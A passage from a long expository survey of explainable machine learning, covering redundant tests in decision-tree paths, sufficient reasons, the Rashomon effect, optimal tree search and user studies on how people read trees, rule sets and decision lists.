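The researchers tested the explanations on 24 recorded situations, running each three times. The system correctly explained every case in which the robot had failed to locate an object, but only 79 percent of those with an unmet precondition. Some errors came from the robot's labels, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a short dictionary of unusual terms raised the figure to 92 percent. One of the researchers graded the answers, as did the language model that had helped produce them. The system still needs a study with users.

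The user can also correct the robot. If the robot refuses to open a drawer because its records show the drawer as open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system changes the record. The 2017 algorithms assume that the robot's model is right and correct only the listener's. If Fetch's designers had listed the tucked arm as a requirement by mistake, the robot would give the supervisor the same explanation, and the explanation would be just as complete.

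*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. In systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, optimal planning is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can find the best plan in every case. A program therefore can't always check whether an explanation is complete. Model reconciliation is still a standard way to describe the problem, and the review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) uses it for robots that explain themselves to people.

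### Written reasoning from language models

Kambhampati has since made a related criticism of language models, many of which write pages of apparent reasoning before they answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this text does not reliably explain the answer, even when it reads like a person thinking. In one experiment, they trained models on mazes and the steps a search algorithm took to solve them. Models trained on mazes paired with the steps for different mazes solved new ones about as well, or better. In a separate study with people, seeing the written reasoning or a summary of it made participants more likely to accept wrong answers. Other researchers see more value in the text, and Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that some have publicly urged developers to keep it readable so that people can monitor the models. Both sides may be partly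 right. The text can be useful for monitoring if it reveals problems fairly often, but to explain an answer it has to give the reasons that led to it. The maze experiment is also limited evidence about large commercial models, which have much broader training. Still, a program could check each of PRIAR's validations against the plan and the domain model, and there is no comparable general test for free text.

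## Whether a tree path or a fired rule states the reason for a decision

The usual explanation for a decision tree's output is the path that led to it. For a decision list, it is the rule that fired, meaning the first one that applied. A path can include tests that made no difference to the output, as with the firm green tomato. Breiman gave trees an "A+" for interpretability in 2001, and many later writers assumed that a path explains an output well. Since 2020 researchers have measured how often paths include unnecessary tests and how hard it is to find the tests that matter.

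### Four tests where two are enough

The charity described earlier pays the fees of students who are poor and have good grades, or who are orphans and live locally. As a formula, this is (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄). Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, gave all 16 possible cases of this formula to a standard tree learner. In the charity's terms, the resulting tree has these seven paths:

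| Path | Tests | Charity pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not poor, not an orphan | no |
| 2 | not poor, orphan, not local | no |
| 3 | not poor, orphan, local | yes |
| 4 | poor, good grades | yes |
| 5 | poor, weak grades, not an orphan | no |
| 6 | poor, weak grades, orphan, not local | no |
| 7 | poor, weak grades, orphan, local | yes |

A student who is poor, has weak grades, is an orphan and lives locally (1011) follows path 7, which tests all four attributes. A local orphan follows path 3 if she is not poor, path 4 if she is poor with good grades, and path 7 if she is poor with weak grades. The charity pays on all three paths, so x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 are enough to determine the answer. Both are necessary, because this student would end at path 5 if she were not an orphan and at path 6 if she were not local, and the charity does not pay on either path.

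Someone who read path 7 as the reason for the award might conclude that her weak grades had helped her. The tree is not badly built, since removing any of its tests would change some answers.

In symbols, if f is the function that the model computes, a set S of attributes guarantees the output for a case v when

for every case x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

A sufficient reason is a set of attributes whose values guarantee the decision, with none that could be removed without losing that guarantee. Adding attributes never breaks the guarantee, so a program can check that every attribute is needed by trying to remove each one on its own.

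For numerical attributes this definition is too narrow, because it gives reasons such as "age = 70". *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) therefore uses the conditions on the path as reasons, such as "older than 62.5".

With that change, we can check the San Diego heart-attack tree by hand. A 70-year-old with sinus tachycardia whose pressure stayed above 91 is at high risk, but his blood pressure is not part of the reason, since he would also be at high risk if it were lower. Without tachycardia, he would not be at high risk at any age, so the age test would be unnecessary. Two of the tree's four paths therefore have three tests each, one of which is unnecessary. The 2022 paper reports the same figures for a four-leaf tree, almost certainly this one, from the first chapter of the 1984 CART book.

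### How much longer a path can be

The charity's formula has two pairs of attributes, but a formula of this kind can have any number of pairs. Suppose it has 50, and in one case the first attribute of every pair is true but the second is true only in the last pair. A tree that goes through the pairs in order tests all 100 attributes, while the sufficient reason contains only the last two. With n attributes, the path has n tests and the reason still has two, so there is no limit to how much longer the path can be than the reason.

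The 2022 paper proves that for some functions, every decision tree has this problem. Suppose an alarm sounds if any of ten detectors senses smoke. Whichever detector a tree tests first, smoke there is enough to decide that the alarm sounds. If there is no smoke, the tree must test another detector, and so on until one senses smoke or all ten have been tested. Every tree that gets all cases right therefore has a path with ten tests, on which only the last detector senses smoke. Smoke at that detector is the sufficient reason for the alarm.

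### Finding the tests that matter

For a tree, a program can find a sufficient reason quickly. Every case follows exactly one path, so a set of facts guarantees "yes" if it rules out every path to "no". For student 1011, these are:

| Path to "no" | Facts about her that rule it out |
|---|---|
| 1 | poor, orphan |
| 2 | poor, local |
| 5 | orphan |
| 6 | local |

The program starts with all four facts and tries to drop each in turn. It drops "poor" because "orphan" and "local" still rule out every path in the table. It drops "weak grades" because that fact rules out no paths. It keeps "orphan" to rule out path 5 and "local" to rule out path 6.

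The running time is at most proportional to the number of attributes times the size of the tree. In the 2020 experiments, one tool took an average of 70 seconds to learn a tree, and removing the superfluous tests took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree.

This method finds a reason from which nothing can be dropped, but a shorter one may exist, and finding the shortest is NP-hard. There may also be many sufficient reasons. In one learned tree, a path with ten tests had 39, each with two to four attributes.

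### Redundant paths in learned trees

Izza and colleagues searched trees learned from 80 public data sets for redundant paths, which contain at least one superfluous test. With Interpretable AI, a commercial tool designed to produce readable trees, 32 percent of paths were redundant on average, even though no path could have more than six tests. The average was 47 percent with ITI, an older program that grew deeper trees. In most data sets, between a sixth and a half of the tests on redundant paths were superfluous.

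The paper also reports that redundant paths cover up to 98 percent of all possible cases in some ITI trees. This figure weights every combination of attribute values equally, including those that never occur, so it does not measure how many real patients or borrowers would get an explanation with unnecessary conditions.

Some comparisons in the 2022 paper also exaggerate the problem, because they count tests in the path but attributes in the sufficient reason. In a deep tree for census data, one path has 16 tests and a sufficient reason has only five attributes. The data set has just 12 attributes, so the path must test some of them more than once.

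Still, redundancy is common. All 24 trees that the 2022 paper took from textbooks and articles had at least one redundant path. Trees optimized for accuracy and a small number of leaves also had redundant paths. One such tree, which predicts the results of tic-tac-toe games with 83 percent accuracy, has eight paths, six of them redundant. On one path it tests five squares before predicting a win for X, although it predicts a win whenever X holds both right-hand corners. Those corners explain the tree's prediction but not an actual win, since X can hold both and lose.

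### Why lists are harder to explain

A fired rule can also contain superfluous conditions. If each path of the charity's tree becomes a rule in a decision list, the rule for student 1011 has four conditions, and again two are enough. A fired rule can also be too short, because it omits the hidden conditions discussed earlier. In the stroke list, the rule that gave the 76-year-old woman a risk of 23.8 percent mentions only her mini-stroke. The sufficient reason for that figure is that she had a mini-stroke, has no recorded cerebrovascular disorder, and is not paralyzed on one side.

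Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sufficient reason for every decision list unless P = NP. They showed how to turn a satisfiability problem into a list. The hotel dinner from the planning section can illustrate this, if the hotel now serves each course either hot or cold and still has to offer every guest a dish they like. The list for judging menus is:

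1. If guest 1 likes nothing on the menu, reject it.
2. Otherwise, if guest 2 likes nothing on the menu, reject it.
3. Continue in the same way for every other guest.
4. Otherwise, accept it.

If guest 1 likes only hot soup, cold fish and hot pie, the first rule's condition is the term "cold soup and hot fish and cold pie".

The sufficient reason for rejecting a menu that guest 1 dislikes entirely depends on whether any possible menu suits everyone. If none does, the list rejects every menu, so the reason is empty because nothing about this menu affects the decision. If one does, the reason must include at least one dish. A fast method for finding sufficient reasons would therefore also quickly determine whether a menu that suits everyone exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

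Finding the reason for one of a decision list's outputs can be hard even when the list is easy to learn. The problem is NP-complete even if each rule has only three literals, although Rivest's algorithm can learn such lists in polynomial time.

In practice, a SAT solver (a program for satisfiability problems) often handles the problem quickly, even though the worst cases are hard. To check whether an attribute can be left out of a reason, the solver searches for a case that matches on the remaining attributes but gets a different output. If no such case exists, the attribute is unnecessary.

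Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tried this on 360 lists that CN2 had learned from 72 data sets. The lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules, and the largest translated into almost four million logical constraints. For every list, the program found all the sufficient reasons for all the cases in the data within its 30-minute limit. Finding one reason took negligible time.

The researchers left out methods such as CORELS, partly because these produced lists too short to be interesting for their purposes. The experiment therefore shows that a computer can explain lists too long for anyone to read, but it does not show that people need such help with a list of four rules. The computed reasons were also sometimes long, averaging almost 16 attributes for some data sets.

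### Rules that contradict each other

When rules have no order, two of them may apply to the same case and give different answers. The program then has to resolve the conflict, so neither rule guarantees the output. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva looked for such conflicts in models from widely used tools. With Orange, a data-analysis package that includes CN2, about half the pairs of rules with different answers could apply to the same case, compared with 99 percent with Boomer.

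Boomer's rules conflict by design, because it predicts by combining many rules that partly correct each other. The Orange figure is more worrying, since people might well read Orange's rules one at a time. But the figure also includes conflicts that arise only for combinations of values that may never occur in a real case.

Decision trees can't have such conflicts, because each case follows only one path. They had far more superfluous conditions, however. A condition can be superfluous because other rules or paths with the same answer cover the cases that it excludes, as with blood pressure for the 70-year-old with tachycardia. The table covers the classification models whose analysis finished within an hour:

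| Tool and type of model | Models | Models with such conditions | Average share of conditions in those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, trees | 175 | 175 | 33% |
| Interpretable AI, trees | 177 | 135 | 10% |
| Orange, rule sets | 115 | 13 | under 1% |
| Boomer, rule sets | 164 | 20 | under 1% |

Scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, grows its trees greedily, whereas Interpretable AI optimizes the whole tree. Optimizing the whole tree seems to reduce the redundancy. Many trees also had a simpler kind of redundant condition, such as "over 50" on a path that later requires "over 60".

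The paper also shows that if no rules conflict and no condition is superfluous, the rule that fired is itself a sufficient reason for the decision, so people can read the explanation directly from the model instead of computing one.

### Is the shorter reason the better explanation?

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, calls it a myth that trees and lists are interpretable by nature, and argues that even these models need a program to compute their explanations. This conclusion depends on the meaning of "interpretable", which Marques-Silva equates with having short explanations that contain nothing superfluous. Many trees fail that standard. According to the 2022 paper, this matters in practice because unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that decide a diagnosis.

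But a path accurately describes how the program reached its output, whereas a sufficient reason may not. Suppose another student is poor, has good grades, is an orphan and lives locally. The charity's tree follows path 4, which tests only whether she is poor and has good grades. "Orphan and local" is also a sufficient reason for the award, although the program tested neither fact. Izza and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only attributes from the path.

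Even then, the shorter reason can omit some of what the program checked. For student 1011, "orphan and local" leaves out that the program also checked her family's poverty and her grades. She might object to having had to disclose them. The omission could be more serious if a bank's tree tests an applicant's sex. If sex made no difference to one applicant's result, it would not appear in the sufficient reason, but a regulator would still want to know that the bank had used it.

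For trees, there is little need to choose between the full path and a shorter explanation. A program can print the whole path and mark the tests that did not affect the answer, because finding them takes a fraction of a second. The 70-year-old's doctor would then see that the tree tested the patient's blood pressure but would have classified him as high risk whatever the reading.

Computed explanations are easier to justify for long decision lists than for small trees. A late rule in a list may have hidden conditions that come from hundreds of earlier rules, whereas a careful reader can find the superfluous tests in a four-leaf tree in a minute or two.

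## Different trees that fit the same data equally well

A sufficient reason explains an output of one particular tree, but many other trees with different tests can often fit the same records equally well. Seventeen years after the CART book, Breiman (2001) reported in *Statistical Modeling* that removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on new cases.

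Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. It also occurs with other kinds of model. A statistician choosing 5 of 30 attributes to predict something has about 140,000 possible sets, and many of them usually give an error within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points. He got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

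### Clay soil or a valley

Trees are prone to this effect because CART never reconsiders a split. If two questions are nearly tied for first place, a few cases can decide between them, and the rest of the tree depends on that choice. Take an invented survey of 100 houses, 40 of which have damp basements:

| Houses | Soil | Location | Fault | Basement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | clay | valley | none | damp |
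| 6 | clay | hill | old pipes | damp |
| 5 | sand | valley | broken gutter | damp |
| 2 | clay | valley | none | dry |
| 3 | clay | hill | none | dry |
| 3 | sand | valley | none | dry |
| 52 | sand | hill | none | dry |

Of the 40 houses on clay, 35 are damp, compared with 5 of the 60 on sand. Of the 39 houses in the valley, 34 are damp, compared with 6 of the 61 on the hill. Splitting on soil lowers the Gini index by 0.301 and splitting on location lowers it by 0.285, so CART splits on soil first. Among the houses on sand, splitting on whether the gutter is broken then picks out all five damp ones. Pruned to three leaves, this "clay tree" predicts damp if a house stands on clay or has a broken gutter.

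If we remove two of the six houses with old pipes from the survey, the improvement becomes 0.293 for soil and 0.310 for location, so CART starts with location. Among the houses on the hill, old pipes identify all the damp ones. The resulting "valley tree" predicts damp if a house stands in the valley or has old pipes.

Each tree misclassifies 5 of the original 100 houses, and the two trees give the same answer for 94, but they have no attributes in common. Someone who saw only the clay tree might drain the soil and mend the gutters, while someone who saw only the valley tree might replace the pipes. This is masking again, except that which attribute masks the other depends on two houses.

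### Breiman's grades

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He preferred to combine many trees in a "forest". The program grows 50 or 100 trees, each time altering the data or adding some randomness to the choice of splits, and the trees then vote on each new case. In his favorite version, the random forest, each node can use only a few randomly chosen attributes. A forest benefits from the instability of individual trees, because different trees make different mistakes and the vote cancels many of them.

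He compared forests with single CART trees on ten data sets. The table gives the percentage of new cases that each misclassified:

| Data set | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 |
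| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest was more accurate every time and often halved the error. But nobody can easily follow a vote among 100 trees, so Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterward.

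### District N

Breiman had seen how readily people draw conclusions from a single tree. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal cases in Colorado, grew a large tree from the court records, and explained it to judges. One split separated District N, where cases took longer, and on his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

The split showed that cases in District N had taken longer, but not why. The district might have had harder cases or too few judges. A slightly different set of records might also have produced an equally accurate tree without that split, and the judges would then have discussed something else. A tree fully explains its own outputs, since it is the model that produces them. But it is much weaker evidence about which attributes matter in the world, because the attributes it uses depend partly on which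 of many good trees the program happened to find.

### Rudin's reply

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop the stroke list, challenges the Occam dilemma in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). She argues that Breiman confused decision trees in general with the trees that CART finds. CART never optimizes the whole tree, so a good small tree may exist even when CART finds a poor one. Rudin makes some allowance for the weaker computers of Breiman's time, but still thinks he should not have judged all decision trees by CART's results.

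She also uses the Rashomon effect to argue against the dilemma. If a problem has a great many good models, some of them are likely to be simple. Suppose a complicated curve predicts ozone levels well, and every curve close to it predicts them about as well. If the range of acceptable curves is wide enough, it will probably include a smoother one with a shorter formula.

According to Rudin, noise makes it common for different trees to fit the same data equally well. Data are noisy in her sense when two cases with the same attributes can have different outcomes, as with heart-attack patients. Complex models generalize poorly from noisy data, so people turn to simpler kinds of model, many of which perform about equally well. She saw this when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. The records were extremely noisy, and no complex method did better than logistic regression. The simpler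 model also let the power company's engineers spot problems in the data.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, had made a similar point in a published comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this case was an exception, but Rudin believes such cases are the norm for noisy data in tables.

Her argument requires that the simple models can approximate the complex ones and that there is enough noise for many models to be about equally good. She accepts that it doesn't apply to recognizing images or processing language, where the input usually determines the right answer and very large neural networks do far better than simple models. Breiman's table partly fits this distinction. The forest barely beat the single tree on diabetes, where both were wrong about a quarter of the time, but it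 cut the error on letters by almost three-quarters. The glass data fit less well, because both models made many errors but the forest was still 8 points better.

Rudin's simple models also include generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each attribute. So even if she is right that some simple model usually matches a forest, that model need not be a tree.

### Searching with bounds

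Programs that search for the best tree often define it as the one with the lowest cost-complexity R, which is the share of cases the tree misclassifies plus a penalty λ for each leaf. CART uses this measure only to prune a tree it has already grown. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes the fastest exact methods, which search all the trees up to a chosen depth without checking each one.

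These methods save work by dividing the problem. Once the first question is fixed, the best subtree for one answer doesn't depend on the subtree for the other, so the program can find each separately and add their scores. Different orders of questions can also lead to the same group of cases, so the program can find the best subtree for that group once and store it. For example, the houses on clay soil in the valley form the same group whether the tree splits on soil or location first.

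Lower bounds on cost save more work. If λ is 0.02, a single leaf for the 60 houses on sand costs 0.07, with 0.05 for five errors and 0.02 for the leaf. Any split creates at least two leaves, so it costs at least 0.04. A split on broken gutters makes no errors and costs 0.04, so the program can stop looking for a better subtree.

The 40 clay houses also have a penalty of 0.07 as a single leaf, and no split lowers it, so the clay tree has a total penalty of 0.11. A tree with six leaves would have a penalty of 0.12 for the leaves alone, so the program can reject every tree with six or more leaves. It also rejects a first question once the lowest possible total penalty for the two resulting groups exceeds the penalty of a tree it already has. CORELS uses the same kind of reasoning for decision lists.

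The valley tree also scores 0.11, and no tree scores lower, so there is no single best tree for these houses. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that different exact programs can return different trees when there are ties like this. A proof that a tree is optimal therefore doesn't always explain why the program chose it over another tree.

Exact search slows down quickly as trees get deeper. Babbar and colleagues noticed that good trees mostly make greedy choices near the leaves, and that greedy choices near the top do more damage. Their program, SPLIT, therefore starts by searching thoroughly only in the upper levels, assuming greedy splits below them, and then optimizes the lower parts separately. On data about bicycle rentals in Washington, an exact method took roughly 1,000 seconds and SPLIT about 10. Babbar and colleagues also proved that on some data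 SPLIT gets almost every case right while a greedy program does hardly better than guessing. This can happen when, as with the bolts and nuts, neither question looks useful until the other has been asked.

### Listing every good tree

Researchers can now look at all the good trees instead of one. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose cost is within a margin ε of the lowest cost R*:

R(T) ≤ R* + ε

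For the houses, with λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, it contains the 18 trees whose objective value is at most 0.12. Four have three leaves: the clay tree, the valley tree, and a version of each with its two questions in reverse order. The other 14 have five leaves, test all four attributes, and misclassify only two houses. Twelve of the 18 start with the gutter or the pipes, which CART would never test first.

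A program lists such a set by keeping every subtree that could still be part of a tree within the limit, instead of only the best subtree for each group. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) did this for small trees on real data and showed that the trees in a random forest are not a good sample of the set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a program that produces the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after any number.

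Babbar and colleagues used the same λ and ε as in the house example, with up to five questions per path. Their approximate method found 27 trees in the Rashomon set for the criminal records used to study COMPAS, 528 for a set of home-equity loans, and 850 for a collection of e-mails, though the true sets may be larger. Listing the exact sets for ten resampled versions of each data set took between two and a half minutes and four hours. The approximate method took at most six and a half minutes and gave nearly the same ranking of attributes by importance.

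Such rankings are better evidence than a single tree. The clay tree alone suggests that location and pipes are irrelevant, but each of the four attributes appears in 16 of the 18 good trees. Rudin recommends measuring importance across many good models and many resampled versions of the data.

To estimate the effect of one attribute, she prefers to compare cases that are otherwise almost identical. Among the valley houses without faults, 29 of the 31 on clay are damp, but none of the three on sand are. On the hill, no house without a fault is damp on either soil. This suggests that clay causes damp only in the valley, which neither the clay tree nor the valley tree shows. But three houses is a small sample, and those on sand may differ in some way that nobody recorded, such as having better drains. Listing more trees from the same records wouldn't reveal such a cause.

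### What optimizing the whole tree gains

If greedy search caused the Occam dilemma, optimal trees should be clearly more accurate than CART's. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites several studies that found gains of a few percentage points. Other studies found that CART was better. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024; last revised 2026) traces much of the disagreement to whether researchers had limited the depth of CART's trees.

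They compared the two approaches on 109 real data sets, each with two classes and at most 100,000 cases. With the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large.

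Optimization therefore mainly gives a smaller tree for the same accuracy. Smaller trees matter for explanation, and this result supports part of Rudin's reply, since CART's trees are often larger than they need to be. But optimization probably wouldn't close most of the gap between trees and forests in Breiman's table, where the forest led by more than 2.5 points on seven of the ten data sets. Comparing the gain from optimization with that gap is rough because the data sets differ.

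Van der Linden and colleagues tested CART and the optimal method on artificial data generated by a tree with eight leaves. Given enough noise-free examples, both methods classified every new case correctly, but CART's trees had 11 leaves on average and the optimal method's had eight. When they limited CART to the original tree's depth, its accuracy stopped improving at about 98 percent, however many examples it had.

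Some researchers had worried that optimal trees would overfit, because a thorough search has more chances to find patterns due to luck. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* also warns that the best tree for the training data may not be the best for new cases. In the comparison, optimal trees did overfit small data sets when their size was not tuned. When cross-validation set their size, they were more accurate than CART trees of the same depth, and on artificial data with random errors they also beat unlimited CART trees. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) shows theoretically that, for a certain class of functions, the error of optimal trees falls with more data at the best rate any method can guarantee.

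In their 1984 book, Breiman and his colleagues advised against choosing splits by the number of errors. The comparison by van der Linden and colleagues confirmed that greedy programs do better with the Gini index, but found that optimal trees do better when errors are minimized directly. A greedy program needs the Gini index because it chooses each split without calculating what later splits will achieve.

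Small optimal trees were less accurate than CART trees without a depth limit on two kinds of data. The first was data in which a weighted sum of attributes separated the classes, because a larger tree can approximate the diagonal boundary in smaller steps. The second was very large data sets, with hundreds of thousands of cases, where unlimited CART kept improving as it received more examples but optimal trees limited to eight leaves could not. Some of CART's trees had tens of thousands of nodes, too many for a person to read. With 10,000 examples from a data set about electricity prices, CART needed more than 100 leaves to reach about the same accuracy as an optimal tree with eight.

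### How hard the search is

In 1976, before he introduced decision lists, Rivest and Laurent Hyafil proved that finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard. Exact programs can still solve many practical problems, but they have limits. The program used by van der Linden and colleagues took minutes to find the best tree of depth four for a million cases with 50 yes/no attributes. With 300 attributes, it needed more than two hours for 100,000 cases.

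NP-hardness doesn't establish how long the search must take, so researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis to prove more specific lower bounds for many problems, including some about decision trees. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability in which each condition involves three literals. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

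In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), explains that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n · log log n / √(log n), which is smaller than cn for any fixed c > 0 once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by one of the company's models.

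Lower bounds for decision trees that relied on the hypothesis therefore need new proofs, though they may still be true. Hyafil and Rivest's theorem is unaffected because it does not rely on the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open.

The refutation won't make it faster to find a tree. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers already use.

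## Experiments on how well people read trees, lists and rules

Michie's story about the chess masters was an anecdote. Later researchers ran experiments in which they gave people small trees, tables and rules, asked questions about them, and recorded how long people took to answer and how often they were right.

These experiments can measure at least three abilities. Take the San Diego heart-attack tree and a 70-year-old patient with sinus tachycardia whose blood pressure stayed above 91. A doctor might be able to:

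- work out the model's output, by following the path to "high risk"
- judge what would change the output, such as the absence of tachycardia
- notice when the model is wrong, perhaps because this patient's fast heartbeat comes from a fever

Noticing an error takes medical knowledge as well as careful reading, so a doctor could follow the tree perfectly and still miss its mistakes. Researchers most often test whether people can work out the model's output, which they call forward simulation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses this test but treats forward simulation as only one of several abilities that make up understanding.

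### Trees compared with weights

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested two of these abilities with 340 online participants. A neural network used six attributes to sort wines or mushrooms into two types. Some participants saw a decision tree that imitated the network, with two or three levels of questions. Others saw a weight for each attribute, to multiply by the attribute's value before adding up the results. Another group saw a mixture of both.

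Each participant predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. With the tree in view, they were right 79 percent of the time for mushrooms and 75 percent for wine. From memory, they were right 64 percent of the time for both. Guessing would score 50 percent, and following the tree perfectly would score 90 percent, because the tree disagreed with the network in one case out of ten.

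People who had seen the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them. For wine, they scored 72 percent from memory, which was better than the tree group. For mushrooms, the tree group did better when the explanations were visible, scoring 79 percent against 66 percent. In an earlier round, students who thought aloud while recalling a tree sometimes mixed up its thresholds, and one used 0.56 where the tree had 0.72. Point scores such as CHADS₂ may therefore suit doctors who work from memory better than trees do.

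Participants then had to change one attribute to make the network change its answer. For wine, this worked in 27 percent of attempts with the tree and 44 percent with the weights. Misreading explains only part of the tree's low figure. If the tree's last question is whether sulphates are above 0.5, someone who lowers them to 0.49 has read the tree correctly, but the network's threshold may be different, so its answer may not change. This can't happen with a CART tree that makes the decisions itself.

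### What slows down readers of a tree

In the survey by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, the tree was the model. They asked 69 computer science students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists about trees that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. Of the 69, 52 completed the whole survey, which had 98 questions. Four of its tasks had right and wrong answers:

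| Task | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Say which attributes must change, stay the same or don't matter for another result | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property of some members of a class, such as birds that can't fly | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

People were less accurate at judging what would change the output than at working out the output itself. The difference in time between the two tasks is less informative, because the harder task also needed more mouse clicks.

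The depth of the leaf that people had to reach slowed them down most. In the classification task, going deeper significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons. With the San Diego tree, it takes one question to classify a patient with low blood pressure and three to classify some others. Piltaver and colleagues therefore recommend putting the most common and important cases near the top. Falling rule lists similarly put the rules for the patients in most danger first.

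Participants also rated whole trees, and their average ratings correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with the tree's depth (0.57). This gives some support to the common practice of measuring a tree's readability by its number of leaves, at least for trees this small.

Leaf counts can mislead when trees use different kinds of questions, because the count doesn't show how hard the questions are. *Literati* (2026) describes trees with more flexible splits, one of which needed 20 leaves to match the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. People may not find the smaller tree easier to read if its questions are harder.

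Participants preferred a diagram to the same tree in plain text by an average of 2.31 points on a scale from −3 to 3. They preferred 4 leaves to 10 by 1.92 points, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. The preference for diagrams may be somewhat inflated, since participants had used diagrams throughout the survey.

### Tables, rule sets and lists

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared formats for credit scoring. Their participants were business students who had never used any of them. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The results favored decision tables in which exactly one row applies to each case. The San Diego tree would look like this:

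| Pressure stayed above 91 | Older than 62.5 | Sinus tachycardia | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | any | any | yes |
| yes | no | any | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no |

Each row of a table gives all its conditions, so people can understand it without reading the other rows. That probably helps them check statements, but a table with ten yes/no attributes could need up to 1,024 rows.

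A decision list saves space by leaving conditions out of its later rules. In 2016 Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec tested how this affects readers. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites their experiment as evidence that unordered rule sets are easier to interpret. The participants were 47 students in a Stanford data-mining course. Each saw either a rule set or a decision list for diagnosing six diseases. The researchers' own program produced the rule set, and the Bayesian method used for the stroke list produced the decision list.

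Two questions asked for a written description of the patients with a particular disease. Ten others gave a few facts about a patient and asked whether these were enough to be sure of the diagnosis.

| | Rule set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time for a correct description | 113 s | 397 s |
| Correct answers about whether the facts were enough | 97% | 82% |
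| Time for each of these answers | 28 s | 36 s |

People who read the list often forgot that a rule applies only if the earlier ones have failed. These unstated conditions are negations, and Piltaver and colleagues found that with trees, people took longer to check statements containing "not" and made more mistakes on them.

This is good evidence that people find it hard to describe a whole class from a list. It doesn't show that lists are hard to use for a single patient, because participants were never asked for the output for a complete set of symptoms. The two models also differed in content. The list had no rule for two of the diseases, while 13 percent of patients matched no rule in the set. Some of the set's rules also overlapped, so its users would sometimes need to know which rule takes precedence.

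Other comparisons also differ on which format is best. Piltaver and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which students found trees easier to understand than rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on their experiments, Lage and colleagues mention an older study in which people preferred trees to tables for games. The tasks and data varied so much between studies that a general ranking of formats seems unlikely to hold.

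### Length, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage and colleagues used only unordered rule sets and varied their complexity. They wrote the rules by hand and told participants that a machine-learning system had worked out what certain aliens liked to eat or which medicines they needed. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a suggested recommendation was right, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion was right.

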